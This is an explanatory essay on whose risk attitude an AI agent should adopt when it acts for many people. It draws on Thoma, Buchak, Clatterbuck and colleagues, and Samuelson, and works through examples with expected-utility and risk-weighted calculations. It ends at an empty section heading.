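# Whose risk attitude an AI should adopt when acting for many people

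## What it means to choose under risk for other people

Doctors, trustees, officials, fund managers and now software act for other people, and they often must choose between a safer option and a riskier one that does better on average. Knowing what the other people want and what the odds are does not settle the choice, because people who want the same things and accept the same odds still differ in how much risk they will take. A person's risk attitude is how much average value they will give up to avoid, or to obtain, a spread of outcomes. When one agent acts for many people whose risk attitudes differ, somebody has to decide which attitude the agent will act on.

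*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) raises the question for AI agents, which carry out complex actions with little supervision. In its example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at restaurant A more than twice as much as dinner at restaurant B. Both think they have about a 50% chance of a table at A, which takes no reservations, and are sure of one at B. Nate tries A and Kate goes to B. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not plan correctly for both.

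Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) describes a patient with a life-threatening condition who must choose between two treatments. Neither affects her quality of life, and she values each of her remaining years equally. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it. The average loss under Treatment 2 is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, so a patient who wants the smallest average loss would choose it. Many reasonable people would instead accept an average loss that is 0.2 years greater to avoid the 10% chance of losing 18 years, and it is hard to say what mistake they would be making. Thoma finds both choices intuitively rational. But if the patient's values and the odds leave both treatments open, they don't determine which one a relative, doctor or health official should choose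 for her.

### Prospects and what they are worth

A prospect is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Economists usually say "lottery", which Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, explains as a technical word for any risky option whose probabilities the chooser knows, or acts as if she knew. The person on whose behalf an agent acts is the agent's principal. The standard theory of rational choice attaches a number u(x), the utility, to each outcome x, and ranks prospects by expected utility:

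EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on.

Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) compares £100 for certain with a 50% chance of £300, which pays £150 on average. If someone finds a sure £75 exactly as good as the gamble, £75 is her certainty equivalent for it. Her risk premium is the average minus the certainty equivalent, which is also £75 here, and it measures how much average value she will give up to avoid the risk. Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964) related this premium to a measure of risk aversion for small gambles. Someone who ranks prospects only by their average value is risk neutral and has a premium of zero. A positive premium indicates risk aversion, and a negative one indicates risk seeking. Experiments find some degree of risk aversion in most people. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues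 (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, measured certainty equivalents in language models and found that newer models tend towards risk neutrality.

### Two reasons to refuse a gamble

We cannot tell from the £75 figure why this person dislikes the gamble. Perhaps extra money matters less to her the more of it she has, which would make her utility function for money concave. If her utility is the square root of her winnings, the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √300 ≈ 8.66, the same as the utility of a sure £75 (√75). She then maximises expected utility by taking a sure £100 over a gamble worth £150 on average.

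She might instead value every pound equally but dislike having her result depend on a coin toss. This is pure risk aversion, an aversion to spread in value itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one sure cup to a coin flip between none and two. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside.

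Confusing the two reasons leads to misreading people. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) retells Bengt Hansson's story of a professional gambler who will not trade a book he is fond of for an even chance of no copy or three. A decision analyst concludes that the gambler is risk averse. The gambler calls this nonsense, because he has trained himself to be risk neutral and a second and third copy are worth almost nothing to him. An assistant that agreed with the analyst would invest the gambler's savings too timidly. Thoma, by contrast, stipulates that each extra year of life is worth no less to her patient than the one before, so if the patient refuses Treatment 2, she does so only because she is averse to risk.

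Whether expected utility theory can count a patient like her as rational depends on what utilities measure. On what Thoma calls the substantive reading, they measure how much the person values each outcome. Since the patient values her years equally, each year lost must lower her utility by the same amount. Treatment 2 then has the higher expected utility, so refusing it is an error.

On the formalistic reading, the patient's utilities only summarise her preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive utilities from choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between B for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C, then B's utility is three quarters of the way from C's to A's. Utilities derived this way already reflect any dislike of gambling. If "lose 18 years" has a utility of 0 and "lose nothing" has a utility of 1, equal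 steps per year would put "lose 2 years" at 16/18, or about 0.89. A patient who prefers Treatment 1 must place it above 0.9, because the gamble she rejects has an expected utility of 0.9. Her utility function is therefore concave in life-years even though she values each year the same, and her preference is consistent with the theory.

Stefánsson and Bradley think this defence of expected utility theory gives up too much. People want to explain a choice by the utilities behind it, which they can't do if utilities merely summarise choices. Anyone who uses the theory to give advice also needs utilities that exist before the choice and independently of it. This matters for an AI agent that recommends an option because it maximises the principal's expected utility. The agent needs either information about how much she values the outcomes or a record of her choices among similar gambles, and these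 two sources can lead to different recommendations.

Health economics has this problem in practice. Its usual unit is the quality-adjusted life-year, a year of life scaled for health. Analysts often obtain the scaling from questions that involve no risk, and then maximise the expected total. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* points out that this procedure treats every patient as risk neutral, whatever her actual attitude. Thoma argues that designers of artificial agents do much the same when they write down an objective and build a system to maximise its expectation. Few designers present this choice as a decision about risk.

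A result by the economist Matthew Rabin also gives reason to doubt that concave utility could explain all the caution people show. He proved in 2000 that an expected utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. Since refusing the first bet is ordinary but refusing the second is absurd, something other than the diminishing value of extra money seems to explain the first refusal.

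### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps utility as a measure of value and gives the attitude to risk a function of its own. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts by redescribing expected utility. List the outcomes from worst to best. The person is certain to get at least the worst one. Beyond that, she has some probability of doing at least as well as the next outcome up, a smaller probability of reaching the one after that, and so on. Expected utility is the worst utility plus each step up multiplied by the probability of getting it. Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, first puts that probability through a risk function r:

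REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)·[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)·[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. A convex function such as r(p) = p² gives less weight to improvements that occur only in some cases, so it describes a risk-avoidant person. A concave function such as r(p) = √p gives them more weight, so it describes a risk-inclined person.

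In the medical case, let utility be minus the number of years lost. The worst outcome is −18, and there is a 0.9 probability of doing 18 years better than that. With r(p) = p²:

REU(Treatment 2) = −18 + (0.9)² × 18 = −18 + 14.58 = −3.42

REU(Treatment 1) = −2

This patient prefers the sure loss of 2 years. For her the gamble is as bad as losing 3.42 years for certain, which gives a risk premium of 3.42 − 1.8 = 1.62 years. Other risk functions give other answers:

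| Risk function | Value of Treatment 2 | Value of Treatment 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p (risk-inclined) | −0.92 | −2 | Treatment 2 |
| r(p) = p (risk neutral) | −1.80 | −2 | Treatment 2 |
| r(p) = p² (risk-avoidant) | −3.42 | −2 | Treatment 1 |

The square is only an illustration, and a much milder function would lead to the same choice. The patient is already indifferent at an exponent of about 1.12, so a small error about her attitude to risk could reverse the choice.

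The formula also shows how hard it is to distinguish the two kinds of aversion by observing behaviour. A risk-avoidant person who values every pound equally and has r(p) = p² puts a 50% chance of £300 at 0.25 × £300 = £75, as does the person with square-root utility. The two agree about every gamble that pays one prize or nothing, whatever the prize and odds, but they disagree once the worse outcome is also worth something. An even chance of £100 or £400 is worth £225 to the person with square-root utility and £175 to the risk-avoidant one. An agent that had seen them take only win-or-nothing bets could not predict this difference.

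Buchak's case for the theory relies on choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a prospect with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory can't fit both preferences, whatever utilities it assigns to the three sums, but Buchak's theory can if the risk function is convex. Critics reply that people who choose this way will make plans that they later refuse to carry out, and will sometimes turn down free information. Stefánsson and Bradley object instead that Buchak separates risk attitudes from desires altogether. They would rather let people value chances as well as outcomes, so that disliking a 10% chance of losing 18 years is a desire like any other.

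### What "for many people" can mean

A single decision may affect many people who disagree about which risks to take. In an example from Thoma, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another with a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A ministry that decides which treatments to fund is in a similar position. Since the same decision applies to everyone affected, someone has to combine their risk attitudes or override them. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that if everyone prefers one prospect to another, the group should rank it higher too. It seems plausible, but it conflicts with other principles that seem equally plausible.

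Copies of one system may also make many separate decisions, each for a different principal. Each copy could then follow its own user's risk attitude. But the designer sets the behaviour of all the copies and can look at their combined results. Thoma asks whether such a machine stands in for its individual user or for those who control many machines, such as designers and regulators. She calls this the moral proxy problem and argues that the right amount of risk depends on the answer. Her short LSE article *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) gives one reason the viewpoint matters even before risk is considered. When self-driving cars meet on the road, a regulator can ask which set of driving styles is safest for everybody, whereas an individual owner has to take the other cars' behaviour as given.

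An agent may also serve one user while other people bear the risk. Thoma imagines a self-driving car approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in another car. Expected deaths are 0.003 if it stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes. The passenger, who is the car's user, is safe either way, and the three people in danger never asked the car to act for them. It is far from obvious that the passenger's risk attitude should count here at all. Real products often combine these situations. A fleet of such cars, for example, makes many separate decisions and exposes strangers to risk in each one.

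### The possible answers

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* distinguishes three answers for the simplest case, in which one chooser acts for one patient whose risk attitude is known. On the permissive answer, the chooser may act on any rationally permissible risk attitude, including her own. On the required answer, she must apply a specific attitude, regardless of her own or the patient's. On the deferential answer, she should follow the patient's attitude, or her best guess at it after reasonable efforts to find out.

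Those who think a particular risk attitude is required may disagree about which one. It may be risk neutrality, which means Treatment 2 for every patient. It may be caution, for instance the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable, which presumably means Treatment 1. With many principals, it may also be a single attitude for the whole group. Thoma cites Scharding's proposal that public risks are justifiable when they are acceptable under the population's average risk attitude.

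All this assumes that more than one risk attitude is rational. For someone who thinks only neutrality towards value is rational, the permissive answer is the same as requiring neutrality. They must still decide whether to defer to a patient whose caution they consider irrational.

The right answer may also depend on the chooser's role. Thoma suggests that the case for deference is stronger when the agent makes a choice that would ordinarily be the patient's own, perhaps under her instructions, than when an official decides something that was never hers to decide. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two models for AI agents. A proxy should replicate its user's risk attitude, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that the developer sets or tightly limits to produce good results.

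## The case for following each person's own risk attitude

Defenders of following each person's own risk attitude appeal to the person's interests, her autonomy, and the neutrality that officials owe citizens who disagree. The strength of these arguments depends on whether people care about risk for its own sake or only as part of a strategy for getting other things, a question decision theorists have not settled.

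### Which gambles are in a person's interest

Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, uses a case in medical research to argue from people's interests. Some early studies of possible HIV cures appear to be a bad bet for volunteers, with a small chance of great benefit and a much larger chance of harm. Suppose a volunteer's present state is worth 0 to him, a cure would add 80, and the side effects of a failed treatment would subtract 10. With a 10% chance of a cure, joining has an expected utility of 0.1 × 80 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. He could not join under a rule that admits people only to trials with positive expected utility.

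On Buchak's risk-weighted theory, the trial is instead worth −10 + r(0.1) × 90 to the volunteer, where r is his risk function. This is positive whenever r(0.1) is above 0.111, so he needs to give the better outcome only slightly more weight than its probability of 0.1. With r(p) = √p the trial is worth about 18.5, and with r(p) = p² it is worth −9.1.

Buchak's main step is to compare attitudes to risk with patients' values in medicine. Some people care more about living longer and others about staying physically able. Neither way of valuing health is privileged, so we leave the choice to the patient. Buchak thinks that no way of weighing better scenarios against worse ones is privileged either. When one option does better if things go well and the other does better if things go badly, nobody can say which is in a person's interest without knowing her attitude to risk. A researcher who turned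 the volunteer away for his own good would therefore be mistaken about what is good for him, and the argument doesn't rely on his right to make bad choices.

The argument for respecting a person's risk attitude doesn't extend to their mistakes about the odds. A volunteer who joins a trial because he overestimates the chance of a cure needs correcting. Buchak uses this distinction between risk attitudes and beliefs about the odds to answer the objection that doctors know more than patients. Medical evidence shows a treatment's possible outcomes and how likely each one is, but not whether a given patient should take the gamble. If she is right, an AI agent's better probability estimates don't give it authority over how much risk its user should bear.

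Buchak also argues that research ethics committees should ask whether some reasonable people would accept a trial's risks, and that researchers should then screen out volunteers who are too cautious for it. The usual test is whether a hypothetical reasonable person would accept the risks. She thinks this test excludes bold volunteers from trials that are in their interest and may admit cautious ones for whom the trial is a bad bet. Nicholas Makins defends deference in medicine more generally. Weiss Goitiandia reports, in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients?*, that Makins concludes the patient's risk attitude matters and the doctor's does not.

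Many people feel that choosing something safer for another person than she would choose herself is less bad than choosing something riskier. Buchak replies that the safer choice takes away the person's chance of the good outcome, and that a chooser can't justify this against her informed wishes. Buchak does favour caution when the person's attitude is unknown.

### Autonomy and neutrality

One can defer to people's risk attitudes without accepting Buchak's claim about their interests. Thoma reports in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that Julian Jonker (2020) grounds deference in respect for autonomy, and that Lisa Hecht, in an unpublished 2021 manuscript, calls a refusal to defer objectionably paternalistic. On an influential definition, a person acts paternalistically when, without someone's consent, she interferes with his capacity to set and pursue ends, believing that this will benefit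 him. Because this definition covers pursuing ends as well as setting them, an adviser who shares all her client's goals could still be paternalistic if she overrode how much he was willing to risk for them. According to the economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross, cited by Clatterbuck and colleagues, many welfare economists judge people's welfare by the preferences their behaviour reveals, rather than by expected utility theory, mainly because they worry about paternalism.

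An official who sets policy for a whole population is not choosing on behalf of any one person, so the autonomy argument applies to her less directly. Defenders of deference can instead appeal to liberal neutrality, the principle that the state should not take sides between different conceptions of the good life. Joseph Heath interprets cost-benefit analysis, which takes citizens' preferences as given, as an expression of this principle. If the principle extends to risk, a health ministry that funds whatever yields the most life-years on average is taking sides, because it imposes one view of risk on citizens who reasonably hold another. A ministry that always chose the cautious option would be taking sides too. Neutrality therefore gives officials a reason to consult people's risk attitudes, but it does not determine which policy they should choose when one policy must cover people who disagree.

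### When the gamble pays off

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a fairly cautious saver whose financial adviser made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings and could have lost them all. The bet paid off, leaving her with slightly more money than a safer investment would have. Has she been deprived of anything she values?

On the instrumental view, she has not. Buchak takes this view in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, which treats a risk attitude as a way of pursuing what one wants. A cautious saver and a bold one may want a comfortable retirement equally, but the cautious one thinks it wiser to secure a moderate outcome than to try for a better one. This saver wanted money and got it, though by a method she would not have used.

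On the intrinsic view, people value or disvalue features of the gambles themselves. Stefánsson and Bradley hold this view and treat disliking a risk as a desire like any other. In Paul Weirich's version, a person can count an option's riskiness against it, as well as considering the average value of its outcomes. On both versions, the saver wanted her savings kept out of danger, and the adviser deprived her of that.

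Ordinary examples don't clearly favour either view. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two travellers, Pat and Matt, who equally hate waiting at airports and equally hate missing flights. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early. They could have different strategies for dealing with the same two dislikes. But Pat also seems to mind the wait less because it is the safe option, which suggests that safety is one of the things she wants.

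Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen (2020), in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects*, make the intrinsic view more exact. Working in Stefánsson and Bradley's framework, they prove that the value of any prospect L is a sum of two parts. If we set the zero of the value scale suitably, the sum is:

V(L) = [p₁·V(A₁) + … + pₙ·V(Aₙ)] + [p₁·V(L | A₁) + … + pₙ·V(L | Aₙ)]

Here pᵢ is the chance that the prospect gives to outcome Aᵢ. The first bracket is the prospect's instrumental value, the average worth of its outcomes. V(L | Aᵢ) measures how much better or worse it is, given that Aᵢ happens, for Aᵢ to have come about through this prospect. The second bracket is the average of these terms, which is the prospect's intrinsic value.

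We can apply the formula to Thoma's patient, who must choose between a sure loss of 2 years and a 10% chance of losing 18. Suppose that being exposed to the 10% chance is as bad for her as losing half a year, however things turn out, and that the certainty of the 2-year loss makes it neither better nor worse for her. The gamble is then worth −1.8 − 0.5 = −2.3 to her, so she has good reason to prefer the sure loss, at −2. If her doctor takes the gamble anyway and she is lucky, she ends up at −0.5 because she was still exposed to the risk, but by her own standards she is better off than if the doctor had done as she wished.

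The intrinsic view explains what the lucky patient was deprived of, but that loss can't be her whole complaint. Her stronger complaint is about the decision itself, because the doctor chose the prospect that was worse for her when he chose it. She may also complain that he acted without her consent. Clatterbuck and colleagues treat whether someone has been wronged as a wider question than whether she has been deprived of something she values.

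### If risk attitudes are only strategies

On the intrinsic view, the arguments for deferring to a person's values extend easily to her risk attitudes. If what she values determines what is good for her, or is the best evidence of it, then her values about chances should count along with the rest. As Thoma points out, there would also be no reason to respect her desires about outcomes on grounds of autonomy or neutrality but ignore her desires about chances.

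The instrumental view creates a problem for the argument from interests, and Buchak accepts both. A doctor who gives the cautious patient the gamble is still pursuing what the patient wants, years of life, in a rationally permissible way. Thoma finds it hard to see why a doctor concerned for the patient's good should defer to her any further. Buchak can reply that before the outcome is known, only the patient's attitude ranks the two treatments. But if that attitude is one of several equally reasonable strategies, it is unclear why it should determine what is good for her.

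According to Thoma, Buchak and Jacob Nebel gave a different answer in an unpublished 2021 handout. They held that when reasonable risk attitudes disagree about two gambles, it is indeterminate which is better for a person, whatever her own attitude. Neither of Thoma's two treatments would then be determinately better, even for a patient who firmly prefers the sure loss. This differs from a tie, in which cutting the possible loss from 18 years to 17 would make the gamble better. On Nebel and Buchak's view, the better treatment could remain indeterminate after that change, because a sufficiently cautious but reasonable person would still refuse the gamble. An agent that cared only about the patient's good would then have to avoid options that every reasonable attitude ranks lower, but among the remaining options it would have no reason to follow her preference.

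Autonomy and neutrality might still require deference to a person's risk attitude, since neither depends on what is good for her. Thoma tests this with a shopper who habitually takes the left-hand one of two equally good heads of lettuce. Someone shopping for her who takes the right-hand one doesn't disrespect her. If a risk attitude is a similarly arbitrary habit for choosing among acceptable means, nobody has a reason to copy it.

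The comparison seems unfair to risk attitudes in one respect. The shopper does not mind which lettuce she gets, but the cautious patient cares a great deal about her treatment, since 18 years of her life may depend on it. Thoma and Buchak also describe risk attitudes in ways that do not resemble a habit of choosing lettuces. Thoma herself allows that a risk attitude could be a character trait central to someone's identity, or something like a resolution about how to weigh good chances against bad ones. Buchak's HIV paper describes a risk attitude either as a balance between prudence and venturesomeness or as a view about fairness among one's possible future selves. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) makes the related argument that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people.

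Thoma raises another doubt that is harder to answer. Even if a person has reason to stick to her own resolutions, someone acting for her may not have the same reason. A cautious person may still want, or at least tolerate, an agent that takes more risks than she would. If she says so, such an agent respects her autonomy better than one that copies her caution. The autonomy argument therefore supports following her wishes about how others should act for her, and her risk attitude in her own choices is only evidence of those wishes.

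A person's caution may partly reflect what she values and partly be just a strategy. Thoma cites some evidence for this from Haim Cohen and colleagues (2022). An agent could then owe deference only to the part that reflects her values, though, as Thoma says, the two would be difficult to tell apart in practice.

### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose report OpenAI funded, connect this dispute to the design of AI agents. Their proxy model suits users for whom risk attitudes matter in themselves, and their tool model treats risk attitudes as means to good results. The choice between the models also depends on the agent's job. Unlike a doctor or travel agent, a lawyer or personal assistant has a duty to represent the client faithfully. An AI assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in its user's name, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI,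 also represents its user in this sense. If it takes risks the user never would, it misrepresents the user, even if the meetings go well.

Both models have to meet the same three requirements, which the authors take from work on AI assistants by Gabriel and colleagues (2024). The agent should benefit its user, remain under the user's control, and behave predictably. The models meet them in different ways:

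| Requirement | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes | The agent does things as the user would | The developer follows best practice and studies which strategies work |
| Control | The developer fits the agent to the user | The user makes an informed choice among tools with different risk profiles |
| Predictability | The user knows her own mind and the fit is close | The developer publishes each tool's track record |

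A proxy needs a lot of information about one person, and probably a lasting relationship with her. If developers cannot fit a model to a user closely enough, a proxy offers very little. A tool needs reliable evidence about which strategies work, and users who can understand that evidence.

The three requirements can also conflict. A cautious saver who controls every investment will probably choose government bonds or fixed-term deposits each time. Clatterbuck and colleagues think she will almost certainly end up with much less than if she had included riskier investments. Financial advisers usually limit this control and offer packages that experts manage. Control can reduce predictability too, because a novice may find the results of her own choices harder to foresee than those of an expert's portfolio.

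The saver may be cautious both about losing money this year and about being poor at seventy, so the conflict is not simply between what she wants and what is good for her. An adviser who defers to her caution about losses overrides her caution about poverty, and the instruction to follow her risk attitude doesn't specify which to choose. The proxy model therefore needs an account of which of a person's attitudes have authority, as well as a method for detecting them.

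### Adjustable settings and their limits

Developers have many options between copying the user entirely and fixing one attitude for everybody. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, in order of increasing developer control:

1. The agent copies the user's risk attitude completely.
2. It copies the user except where the attitude is unreasonable.
3. It starts from a default, such as risk neutrality, and moves part of the way towards the user.
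4. It adopts the attitude common in the user's demographic group.
5. The user picks from a menu of agents with fixed attitudes.
6. The developer sets the attitude but varies it with the stakes and the subject, so that a financial agent is more careful than one that books restaurants.
7. The developer sets a single attitude for all contexts.

Clatterbuck and colleagues model their menu on the funds offered to ordinary investors. In an example from the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio with 30% in stocks would have returned 8.1% a year between 1970 and 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one with 80% in stocks would have returned 10.0% a year, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Even someone who knows little about finance can see what she would gain and risk by switching. Clatterbuck and colleagues would like AI agents to come with similar records. A travel assistant with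 several risk settings could show, for each setting, how many flights its users missed and how long they waited in airports.

They also suggest that an agent should check back with the user after a bad result. It could tell her that the outcome had a 20% chance and ask whether she still wants it to make decisions like that one. Her answer would reveal more about her risk attitude than a rating of the outcome would, although someone who has just lost money may be reacting to the loss rather than to the risk.

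A user who makes an informed choice of setting takes on some of the responsibility for the risks that follow, but not every setting should be available. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that reasonable drivers differ in how cautious they are, but think it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car to drive like someone who enjoys going 30 miles per hour over the limit and cutting across lanes of traffic. Most defenders of deference could agree, since such driving endangers other people. A harder case is their example of an investment assistant that puts all of its user's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies, because the loss is mainly the user's own. Buchak's rule for medical trials also allows unreasonable attitudes to be excluded. But whoever decides what is reasonable can be accused of the paternalism that deference was supposed to avoid, and Clatterbuck and colleagues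 offer no general test. They note that people disagree even about driving, where going 30 miles per hour over the limit is reckless but it is less clear whether going 15 over is.

Limits on the risk setting may not be enough. In another of their examples, a user is extremely averse to being late, and her car calculates that it has the best chance of arriving on time if it drives 30 miles per hour over the limit. Her caution about lateness leads the car to drive recklessly. Ruling out only risk-seeking settings would not prevent this, so the limits also have to apply to how the car drives.

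## The case for risk neutrality across many choices and many people

Following a cautious person's risk attitude can look sensible in one decision but produce bad totals over thousands. Defenders of risk neutrality make two arguments from large numbers. The first is that when an agent pools many independent gambles, the total result is very likely to be close to its average, so the agent may as well choose whatever has the best average. The second is that if enough people split one gamble, each person's share is too small for her to mind the risk. People often conflate these arguments, but they have different conditions, and pooling alone does not reduce the risk that each person bears.

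### Many cases under one policy

The pooling argument is central to Thoma's moral proxy problem, the question of whether a machine acts for its user or for those who control many machines. A user faces one choice at a time, while a designer or regulator chooses a policy and must consider its effects across all cases.

In her rescue case, Thoma expects that many human coordinators would save one person for certain rather than take a 50% chance of saving three, even after reflection, and she thinks this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who doubt this, she suggests lowering the chance of saving three to 34%. The gamble still saves slightly more people on average (1.02), but it is very hard to see what would be wrong with saving one person for certain.

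Suppose a designer must set one policy for 100 independent cases of the original choice. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and it does worse than the safe policy only if 33 or fewer gambles succeed, since 33 × 3 = 99. The probability of that is about 0.04%, well below Thoma's bound of 0.5%. She thinks choosing the safe policy here would be unreasonably risk averse.

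The same reasoning applies to Thoma's self-driving car example. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane (a 0.3% chance of one death each time) kills 300 people on average, and changing lanes (a 0.1% chance of two deaths) kills 200. Thoma compares both policies against 250 deaths. Staying has about a 0.14% chance of killing fewer than 250 people (she puts it below 0.1%, which is slightly too low), and changing lanes has about a 0.68% chance of killing more than 250. The chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying is only about 1 in 10,000.

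How many cases a designer needs depends on how much better the gamble is on average. For the two versions of the rescue case, the chance that always gambling saves fewer people than always playing safe is:

| Number of cases | 50% chance of saving three | 34% chance of saving three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 17% | 54% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 46% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 8% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | under 0.001% |

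A rescue service that expects a few hundred such choices could refuse gambles with margins as slim as the 34% gamble's, because taking them would be far from certain to improve its total. Thoma concludes that designers who consider all the cases together should not make agents substantially risk averse. The figures support that conclusion, but they support exact risk neutrality only as the number of cases becomes very large.

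### Samuelson's objection

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. They could call a coin toss, winning $200 if they were right and losing $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused, because he would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of $200, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The rescue case has the same structure, because the gamble gains two lives or loses one compared with saving one person for certain. The colleague's chance of losing money over 100 tosses is therefore also 0.04%.

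Samuelson argued that the colleague was making a mistake. He proved that if someone maximises expected utility and would refuse a bet at every level of wealth he might reach, he must also refuse any sequence of such bets. However the first 99 tosses turn out, he would rather refuse the last one, so he prefers 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

To apply the theorem to the rescue centre, take a coordinator whose utility for saving x people in total is −e^(−x/2), which makes her equally averse to a gamble however many people she has already saved. She values one rescue gamble at about 0.98 certain lives, so she narrowly prefers to save one person for certain. She values a policy of 100 gambles at about 98.3 certain lives, so she also prefers 100 certain rescues, even though the policy saves 150 people on average and almost never fewer than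 100. Her preferences are consistent, but few people would want an ambulance service to follow them.

Samuelson also considered the obvious defence of his colleague, that he was almost sure to come out ahead. As a general rule, this defence would mean choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. Someone following that rule would take a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people would accept. The rule can also lead to circular preferences. Suppose X offers slightly better than even odds of a small gain, and otherwise a large loss. Y changes nothing. Z offers slightly better than even odds of a small loss, and otherwise a large gain. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z. But it ranks Z above X, because X does better only when X brings its small gain and Z its small loss, which happens about a quarter of the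 time.

So Thoma's argument can't rest on near certainty alone. It also depends on how much worse the risky policy does in the rare cases where it falls short. In the rescue case the difference is usually small, since a policy that falls short will most likely save 99 or 96 people instead of 100. The argument would be weaker for a trading system that almost always made money but had a 0.04% chance of bankrupting its owner.

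There are several ways to answer Samuelson. His theorem covers only people who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth within reach, and he warned in a footnote against applying it more widely. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a long sequence of good bets that one would refuse individually is consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual. Thoma replies that nobody in her cases has inconsistent preferences, because different agents face different problems. The coordinator or driver only decides whether to take a single gamble, and refuses it, while the designer only chooses between policies.

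Buchak's theory suggests another reply for someone who does face both problems. With the risk function r(p) = p², one rescue gamble is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 certain lives, so she chooses the certain rescue. But if she evaluates 100 gambles as a single prospect, they are worth about 141 certain lives, because the total number saved varies much less in proportion to its size. On this theory, she should therefore refuse one gamble but accept 100. She must commit in advance, though, because after 99 cases she would prefer the certain rescue in the last one. This is a serious difficulty for a person deciding case by case, but a designer who fixes a policy before release has already made the commitment.

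### Who answers for the policy

Users and designers can sometimes settle on a policy that suits them both. For example, if each driver would choose a selfish setting for her own car but would prefer that everyone had a more altruistic one, she has reason to accept a compulsory setting. Thoma points out that her two cases are different, because the outcomes and probabilities in one rescue or lane change don't depend on what happens in the others. Imposing risk neutrality everywhere therefore doesn't improve the gamble that any particular user faces. It only replaces the choice she would have made, so Thoma concludes that a risk-averse user would not endorse it.

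This conclusion does not follow if the users are also the potential victims. Suppose a driver is as likely as anyone else to be the person at the roadside or a passenger in the other car. The neutral policy then cuts her own chance of being killed in one of these encounters by a third. As a potential victim, she has no reason to object on grounds of risk aversion, because she can only live or die, and she prefers a smaller chance of dying however cautious she is. She may still object as the owner of a car that could kill two people. The argument fails where exposure is unequal, for example if drivers are rarely on foot.

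Thoma thinks that conflicts between the two perspectives cause trouble for the popular view that designers and users share responsibility for what a machine does. If designers build cautious cars to match their users' attitudes, more people will almost certainly die in total, and it seems unfair to blame the designers for a total they ignored on the users' behalf. If they build risk-neutral cars, individual owners will sometimes see their car kill two people in a manoeuvre they would never have chosen, and it seems unfair to blame the owners. Anyone who will be held responsible has some claim to have the decision framed from their own position, but a single design can't satisfy both designers and users. Thoma adds that negotiation wouldn't avoid the problem, because the parties would first have to agree on whether they were negotiating about one case or all of them.

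Thoma doesn't choose between the user's perspective and the designer's. One reason to let the user's attitude count is that she is usually closer to the harm. She decides to deploy the machine, may be present when someone is hurt, and has to live with the memory. But designers determine thousands of outcomes at once, and to build cautious machines they would have to disregard a large and foreseeable number of deaths. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, whom Thoma cites, add that two owners may use identical cars in the same way and only one, by bad luck, meets a stumbling pedestrian. It seems unfair that this owner alone should answer for the result, which suggests holding all users responsible together, or perhaps the manufacturer.

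A policy of neutrality also gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Before self-driving cars, regulators could not tell each driver which way to swerve, and drivers had no time to consult a rule. Thoma calls this a significant restructuring of our moral landscape, and designers who build risk-neutral machines have in effect already accepted it.

### When the cases go wrong together

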